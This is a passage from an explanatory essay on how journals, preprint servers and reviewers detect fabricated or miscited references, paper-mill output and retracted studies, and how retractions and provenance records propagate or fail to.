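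Better writing tools will make screening less efficient. If the newest models seldom invent references and the fabrication rate falls to 0.02%, only about 2% of the flags from the 99%-accurate screening tool will be correct. Editors would then spend nearly as much time on screening as before and find a tenth as many fabrications.

### Comparing the source with the sentence

A *support check* tests whether a cited work says what an author cites it for. The program needs the text of the cited work, finds the passages relevant to the citing sentence, and uses a language model to assess whether they support it. One such tool, SemanticCite, labels each citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, according to Tay. These checks apply to citation, the step at which the beta amyloid and Hawthorne claims gained much of their standing.

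Lack of access to cited papers limits these checks most. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes MisCiteBench, which contains 6,350 expert-validated incorrect citations from 254 fields. Verification accuracy was nearly perfect when the source was accessible, but fell to between 66% and 80% when the cited paper was behind a paywall. Publishers could remove part of this obstacle by letting one another's checkers read their paywalled papers.

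Support checks benefit from a much higher base rate. Reviews of the medical literature found that about 10% of citations misrepresent their source, fifty times the 0.2% assumed for fabrication. At that rate, 47% of a support check's flags would be correct if it had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, rising to 91% with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Editors who can afford only one kind of automated check might therefore find more real problems by checking support, although each check costs more and a misquotation takes longer to confirm than a missing work.

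A checker should detect when a paper cites Jones's critique as evidence for the Hawthorne effect. Miscitations of the 1980 letter on opioids are harder, because the checker would have to detect that the citing sentence left out the hospital setting. A checker that is accurate on clear-cut miscitations may still miss omissions like this.

### Signs of a paper mill

Publishers also screen manuscripts for signs that a paper mill produced them, such as recycled images, misidentified genetic sequences, or text that closely follows a template. These checks test whether a manuscript resembles known mill products and can stop a fabricated paper before publication.

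The best-known sign is the *tortured phrase*, an odd substitute for a standard term, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". These phrases usually appear when someone tries to get past a plagiarism checker by running copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms. Cabanac, the computer scientist whom the dental journal miscited, coined the term with his colleagues, and they built a public screening site that searches for such phrases.

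A program can find a listed tortured phrase almost without error, but a match is less reliable evidence of fraud. Iranian researchers who wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, had probably mistranslated the name of a real technique. One match is a good reason to read a manuscript closely, though an innocent explanation is hard to find when there are a dozen. The method works less well each year because language models can reword a paper without producing such phrases.

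Nobody knows how many mill papers these screens miss, because there is no complete list of mill papers to test them against. The screens could also flag legitimate papers. A laboratory that reuses its own wording across similar experiments can produce papers that look templated, and an author with poor English can look like a mill's customer.

Publishers can detect some signs only by comparing submissions. A paper mill may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and each editor sees only one submission. The STM Integrity Hub, a service run by a trade association, lets publishers screen for such duplicates across companies. An editor must still act on the result, so screening would have done little about the group at *PLOS ONE* who accepted one another's papers, unless somebody else at the journal also saw the warnings.

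### Detectors of machine-written text

A text detector uses the choice and order of words to estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. It does not test whether the passage is true, and Badalova and Mayr point out that it can't show whether a reference exists.

The editors of *PRiMER* found that detectors of AI-written text disagree with one another. Even a perfect detector would do little to identify fabricated papers, because language models now contribute to most genuine biomedical papers too. If they contributed to 99% of fabricated papers and 89% of genuine ones, a positive result would multiply the odds of fabrication by only 1.1.

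Detectors are more useful for measuring whole collections, where errors on single papers matter less. arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, saying that too many were machine-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested this with two detection methods. Machine-written text was more common among reviews, but the estimated number of machine-written papers was almost six times higher among other papers. The policy could also halve submissions on computers and society.

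So the rule doesn't affect most machine-written papers, but it heavily affects one field. There is still a case for treating reviews more strictly, since fabricated references are more common and more harmful in them.

### Bans and rejections

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a tougher penalty on X on 14 May 2026 (the date GPTZero gives). Authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Tay's examples are hallucinated references, a chatbot's comments left in the text and unreplaced placeholder data. After the ban, authors can post a paper on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

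Some conferences also check for fabricated references. According to Li and colleagues, the organisers of ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, rejected 647 submissions without review over 807 fabricated references. These totals mean that at least 487 of the submissions were listed with only one fabricated reference, though the organisers may have stopped looking after finding the first. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate for its automated checker. At ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, final checks found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

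Dietterich, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, justifies severity by arguing that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This argument is convincing for placeholder data, which bears directly on the results. It is weaker for a single bad reference in a background paragraph, which is evidence of carelessness but says little about the quality of the experiments.

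A better argument for strictness is that authors can check their references with much less effort than anyone else, because they know which work they meant and should have a copy. Xu and colleagues' assistants had to search for each work, and each got through only about eight flags per working day, if they worked full time. And if moderators catch only a small share of offenders, a mild penalty gives authors little reason to be careful.

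However, the same ban harms some researchers much more than others. A professor with a long publication record can wait a year, while a doctoral student looking for a job may lose the chance to show new work when it matters most. arXiv's code of conduct makes every author responsible for the whole paper, so a student could also be punished for a reference that a supervisor added. This rule gives senior researchers a reason to read what they sign, but a student is often in no position to insist that they do.

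Checking references is also difficult because authors can make honest errors when citing papers that exist. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the reference entries of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy for individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. After the models revised their entries against official records, 78.3% were fully correct, so better tools can prevent many of these mistakes.

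Whether such an author deserves a penalty depends on the definition of a hallucinated reference, and Kim and colleagues found that conferences have not agreed on one. Changing the definition changed which tool ranked first in their benchmark. The fairest test seems to be whether the author can produce the cited work, in which case the entry needs correcting, while a sanction is easier to justify if they can't. Giving authors a few days to answer a flag would remove most false positives before they harm anyone. Both Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues call for a person to review every flag, and Li and colleagues warn against treating an error as proof of intentional misconduct.

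The number of submissions explains why critics call the ban unenforceable. arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, according to Avasthi (2026). At 50 references each, that is about two million references a month, and a tool with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 20,000 of them. Checking those flags at the pace of Xu and colleagues' assistants would take about 125 people working full time, or about ten if the tool had the false-flag rate of Xu and colleagues' software. Even without systematic screening, the ban may deter careless authors, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

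arXiv then limited the number of papers instead. Since the start of October 2026, each submitter can send in two papers a month and have three under consideration at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. Avasthi objects that the moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even if researchers with AI tools can produce sound results faster. The cap does not test content at all. It slows down a person who posts a dozen weak papers a month, and has no effect on someone who posts one fabricated trial.

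### A fabricated trial with perfect references

Suppose a researcher invents the data for a clinical trial and writes the paper carefully. Every reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it, the English is natural, and there are no images to compare. The paper passes all these checks because none of them involves confirming that the patients existed. Later papers that cite it accurately also pass.

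The sentence about bixonimania in *Cureus* would probably have passed both an existence check and a support check, because the preprint did describe a condition linked to blue light. A program that checks only whether a source supports a sentence would not report the absurdities elsewhere in the preprint.

Automated checks could give a paper with fabricated claims undeserved credibility. If a journal labels an article "references verified", some readers may assume the findings were checked too. A clearer label would state what was checked and what was not, for example "all cited works located; data not examined".

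To detect invented data, journals need to ask different questions, such as whether the hospitals confirm taking part and whether an independent analyst can see the patient records. A request of this kind led to the retraction of the Surgisphere studies. But such requests take time and raise privacy problems, and a skilled fabricator may be able to supply convincing records. Journals could reserve these requests for studies likely to change how doctors treat patients, where a mistake would do the most harm.

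## Tracing and withdrawing a claim after publication

If a fabricated trial gets past every check, the journal can retract it, but the retraction directly changes only the journal's own page. It doesn't alter a copy that a doctor has already saved, or the result of a systematic review that included the trial.

### Late and missing notices

Journals often take years to retract a paper. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a median delay of more than two years. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026), which covers 46,087 retractions, reports that delays vary widely between publishers. Retraction rates vary even more, from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. A publisher with a low rate may have few bad papers or may seldom look for them, so a low rate is no reason to trust a particular paper.

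When a retraction comes late, patents may already cite the paper. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* found 401 US patents that cite retracted work. In 114 cases, the retraction came after the patent office granted the patent, so neither the inventor nor the examiner could have caught it by checking. In 195 cases, it came before the inventor applied, and a better warning might have helped.

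Some retraction notices never reach the databases people check. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared Retraction Watch's database with PubMed and found that PubMed marked 88.8% of the retracted papers it listed. Someone who checks only PubMed would miss about one in nine of these retractions.

Publishers' own pages usually show retractions more clearly. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports that 93.5% of 108 retracted articles had a watermark showing the retraction. But a publisher can mark only its own copy, so PDFs downloaded earlier remain unmarked, as do most copies in the training data that Gracia examined.

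### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations on average. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the matched papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later.

Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a less encouraging result. Studd and colleagues followed the 172 papers that critics reported in 2019, all on clinical trials by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Citations rose and fell similarly whether or not a paper had a notice. They peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, about when the average notice appeared, so much of the citing had already happened. But journals had retracted only 23 of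 the 172 papers, so the study could easily have missed an effect of retraction itself. Mohasel Arjomandi's sample is better evidence on that point because it is about 500 times as large.

Articles that cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Citations to notorious papers mention it more often. In an earlier study they list, 71.7% of citations between 2011 and 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction.

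The 5.4% figure means that readers who encounter a citation to a retracted paper see no mention of the retraction about 19 times out of 20. It doesn't measure how many researchers knew about a retraction, because those who knew may have stopped citing the paper and left no passage to count.

A few retracted papers receive many of the citations made after retraction. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and could trace 397. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 total.

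Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, counted 674 papers that cited already-retracted work in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024, while the number of papers in these fields grew less than threefold. There are now far more retracted papers to cite, with 13,210 retracted in 2023 alone, so the increase doesn't show that authors have become more careless. But Cabanac and Weber-Boer are right to call these citations preventable, because comparing a reference list with a list of known retractions is much easier than proving that a work doesn't exist.

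### Shared data and automatic alerts

For a long time there was no complete public list of retractions to check against. In 2023 Crossref, the DOI registry, had about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch had 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together they covered about 50,000, so only about 7,000 were on both lists. Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database that September, made it free to download and now pays for its upkeep. It has since added the data to the service that other companies' software queries for information about papers.

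A shared database helps only if publishers report their retractions and other services display them. In June 2024, the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body, approved a standard for this. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) covers how publishers should create and pass on the information and how websites should show it. The standard is voluntary, and publishers and database companies must pay for any changes to their own systems. A presentation by Bakker still lists wider adoption as a goal. A publisher can also follow the standard fully without ever acting on complaints, because it would have no retractions to report.

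Reference managers, programs that store and format researchers' references, can use the same data. EndNote, for example, warns users about retracted papers in their libraries. This takes researchers almost no effort, but a failure at any step between the retraction notice and the user's library can prevent the warning. A Retraction Watch reader downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in one batch. The word "retracted" appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote gave no alert. An author who types a reference by hand, or copies it from someone else's paper, can miss the warning too.

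Cabanac's Feet of Clay Detector finds published papers that cite retracted ones. To test how well such a citation predicts retraction, Mohasel Arjomandi took 10.5 million biomedical papers, recorded which cited retracted work as of January 2024, and followed them until October 2026. Journals later retracted 0.27% of the papers with one retracted reference and 0.035% of those with none. Part of the gap arises because retractions cluster in certain journals, but the odds of retraction were still three times as high for papers with a retracted reference as for papers without one from the same journal and year.

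The relative difference is large, but a flag is a poor basis for suspicion because well over 99% of the flagged papers were not retracted. Of the papers that journals did retract, 84% had cited no retracted work. An editor should treat a flag as a reason to read the citing sentence and check what in the paper depends on it.

### Writing to the authors

A check at submission cannot help authors who cited a paper before its retraction. *RetractoBot*, a program from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, emails these authors automatically. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a randomised trial of the program. The researchers assigned 7,958 retracted papers to a group whose citing authors would receive emails and 7,963 to a group whose citing authors would not. In early 2024 the program delivered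 246,749 emails.

The emails had no detectable effect on the rate of new citations over a year of follow-up (estimate −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question said they had not known about any of the retractions in their email. The share among authors in general may be lower, because only about 6% replied and those who were surprised had more reason to reply.

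This is most likely because the emails went to researchers who had already cited a paper, while many new citations come from researchers who have never cited it. The trial didn't measure whether recipients corrected their existing work. A grant and help from Elsevier paid for the project, so recipients needed only the time to read an email, which they were free to ignore.

An editor can also write to the victims of a false citation. In March 2026 a reader told *Disability Studies Quarterly* that one of its new articles cited a paper the reader had never written. Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026) describe in *Editors' Introduction* how they checked all 117 footnotes and found five more references that seemed to be invented. All the false references had entered the manuscript after the first reviewers had read it. The author admitted using AI to generate references that would strengthen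 the article.

The editors retracted it and wrote to the scholars it had falsely cited. One was Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, who told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she suspects most such references "are never discovered". Topaz's audit found that publishers had rarely acted. A scholar who knows about an invented work can search citation indexes for it and warn others who cite it.

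The journal now requires a DOI link for every reference that has one, which makes checking faster. The requirement doesn't cover books and other works without a DOI, and somebody still has to compare each linked paper with its entry, since a chimeric reference can include a real DOI.

Few journals seem to correct fabricated references quickly. In November 2025, a paper in a Springer Nature pharmaceutical journal cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The publisher still had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026).

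Brewin describes MyCites, a proposed tool that would let researchers publicly mark inaccurate citations and would then notify the journal, the citing authors and the cited authors. It would shift the work of finding errors to volunteers, and the proposal would not require journals to respond.

### Redoing the reviews

If a review's conclusion depends on a retracted trial, someone has to recalculate the result, not just add a warning. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested whether an email is enough to prompt a recalculation. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used at least one of 27 retracted trials as evidence without acknowledging the retraction. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45, 39 of them substantially.

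They then wrote up to three times about 86 of these publications, to the authors and in some cases also to the editors. They received replies about 44, or about half. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but didn't lead to more corrections. After a year, only nine publications had been corrected.

Cochrane introduced a more systematic approach in June 2026, using Retraction Watch data to mark retracted studies in its trials database and then looking for reviews that include them. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026) reports that just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews had a retracted study in their analyses. Tang and Cai's rate of 0.15% was lower partly because they counted only paper-mill articles.

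Cochrane immediately puts a note on each affected review and asks its authors to assess the effect on its findings. It tried the procedure on two reviews about fertility. In one, removing four retracted studies left the overall findings unchanged. The Feet of Clay Detector flagged the other, on antioxidants, in December 2023, and Cochrane added a note a year later. By March 2026, journals had retracted seven of the included studies and published formal concerns about two more. The authors will exclude all nine, but only in the next update.

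Cochrane objects to deleting retracted studies from a review at once because the authors would have to rerun the analyses and reassess how certain the evidence is. A new publication date would also suggest to readers that the authors had searched for recent trials when they hadn't. The people who designed the procedure disagreed about when a review should itself be retracted. Some thought it enough if 15% of the data came from retracted studies, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought that including retracted data should rarely be a sufficient reason.

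The review authors do most of this work, years after finishing the original project. A suspicious trial that no journal has retracted also remains in the analysis until somebody raises it separately. Only 17% of the affected reviews in a study that Retraction Watch mentions were Cochrane's, so Cochrane's system covers a small part of the problem.

### What a provenance record proves

A *provenance record*, attached to a paper, dataset or text, shows where the item came from and what has happened to it since. Retraction notices are one kind. Other kinds are available from the start, and each can prove only a narrow point.

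| Record | What it can prove | Use in 2025–26 | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Someone declared a plan by a certain date | Leading medical journals require it | Researchers and the bodies that run registries | The trial may never have taken place |
| Deposited raw data | A data file exists and others can examine it | Some journals require it | Researchers and data archives | The patients in the file may be invented |
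| Author identifier | One account holder claims a set of works | Common, and compulsory at some journals | Universities, publishers and other members | The holder may be fictitious, or a real person may sign false work |
| Signed content credentials | The holder of a digital key vouched for a file's history | Some cameras and image programs, rarely journals | Makers of devices and software | The signed content may be false, or a copy may lose the signature |
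| Watermark in AI output | A particular model probably produced it | Some AI companies' products | AI developers | Editing can weaken it, and other models may leave none |

Two of the studies above show that the reliability of a record depends on who keeps it. Before each step of his work on uncorrected errors, Gracia wrote down his method and predictions and computed a *hash* of the file, a short string that changes if anybody alters the text. He had the hash recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite, which proves that the file existed by the time of the entry. But for three steps, the entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers must rely on his own logs for the order of events. Mohasel Arjomandi also hashed a plan in advance, but put the hash in a lab notebook instead of an outside registry, and openly calls the study "pre-specified"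 rather than preregistered.

Neither record could show that the method worked. Gracia's first search rule for errors in European Union law got only 24 of 30 test cases right, and he had to change it.

Raw data gives outsiders more to examine. In 2026 the psychology journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* retracted a survey on generative AI and confidence at work because its only author refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). A refusal doesn't prove that the data was invented, but if the journal had required the data at submission, the dispute would have come before publication.

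Identity checks help against invented authors and little else. Cochrane now requires the corresponding author of each new submission to link an ORCID iD, a personal identifier for researchers. Anyone can register for one, so an iD is good evidence of identity only if universities or publishers have confirmed the information attached to it. Brewin notes that ScienceOpen, a site for commenting on papers, asks commenters to have five records on their ORCID accounts. This would stop a newly invented expert, but also a patient who had noticed a real mistake. The physician who published 84 letters in a year would still meet the requirement, as would most customers of a paper mill.

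Signed credentials and watermarks give evidence of how someone made a file, so a photograph with a valid signature may still show the wrong experiment. A watermark in a paper's text may mean only that the author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar.

A false claim can have a complete and accurate record of origin. The preprint on bixonimania, an invented disease, had a DOI and a correct posting date, just as a preprint on a real disease would.

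### Following a claim to its data

Most of these repairs track papers, but a laundered claim can keep spreading without any citation to its source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper. After the retraction, 35 papers described its methods or results, and the researchers examined 161 citations of those 35. In 23 cases, the citing authors relied on the retracted information without citing the retracted paper. A reference manager would not have warned these authors, because the retracted paper wasn't in their reference lists.

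*CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) proposes a way to record why an author cites each work. It sets out 23 machine-readable relationships, including "confirms", "refutes", "uses data from" and "obtains background from". The scheme also records the type of work cited and whether it shares authors with the citing paper.

Shotton cites Greenberg's study of beta amyloid as a reason for having such data. Greenberg had to label every citation by hand. If the citing authors had labelled them, a program could have removed the reviews, kept the papers with original data and separated support from criticism. If the names of the laboratories had been added, the program would also have shown that all the supporting data came from one laboratory.

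CiTO labels connect whole papers, though, and a paper may make dozens of claims. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, proposed a record for each claim. At its simplest, this consists of a sentence and the name of whoever stated it. A fuller record links the claim to the data, methods and other claims that support it, and to any challenges. A program could then look for a claim's evidence as follows:

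1. Follow every link from the claim to something that supports it.
2. If the link leads to another claim, follow that claim's links too.
3. Stop on reaching data, a claim with no support, or a claim already visited.
4. Count the separate datasets.

If ten papers all depend on one review of one experiment, the program would count one experiment. It would count zero for pseudoaddiction, because none of the articles about it had tested it. The citations for the coati's nickname would form a loop. The program would count one for bixonimania because it would include the invented trial, so a person still has to check the results.

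Neither system is in general use. In 2010 Shotton called it "a scandal" that reference lists were not free to use. That part of the problem has since been largely solved. The open collection that Mohasel Arjomandi used contained 1.96 billion citation links in January 2024. But a link by itself doesn't show why one work cites another.

In 2014, Clark, Ciccarese and Goble identified two obstacles to putting claims in a formal structure. Authors have little incentive to do it, since they get credit for publishing the claims anyway, and the software for it was poor. Authors would do the work, and later readers would get most of the benefit. Authors can also choose the wrong label, either to mislead or by mistake. Those who cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect as support for it would presumably have labelled those citations as support. Even so, the critics could have found the errors by searching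 for those labels.

Software can now add some of the labels after publication. Brewin mentions scite, an index that reports whether later papers support a study, contradict it or only mention it. Language models could extract claims and their supporting sources in the same way, which would shift the work from authors to whoever runs the program. They would make the same kinds of mistakes as the support checks some editors run before publication, and paywalls would limit them in the same way. An error in one link could hide a source or make one study look like two, so a count from such a program is best used to decide which claims to trace by hand.
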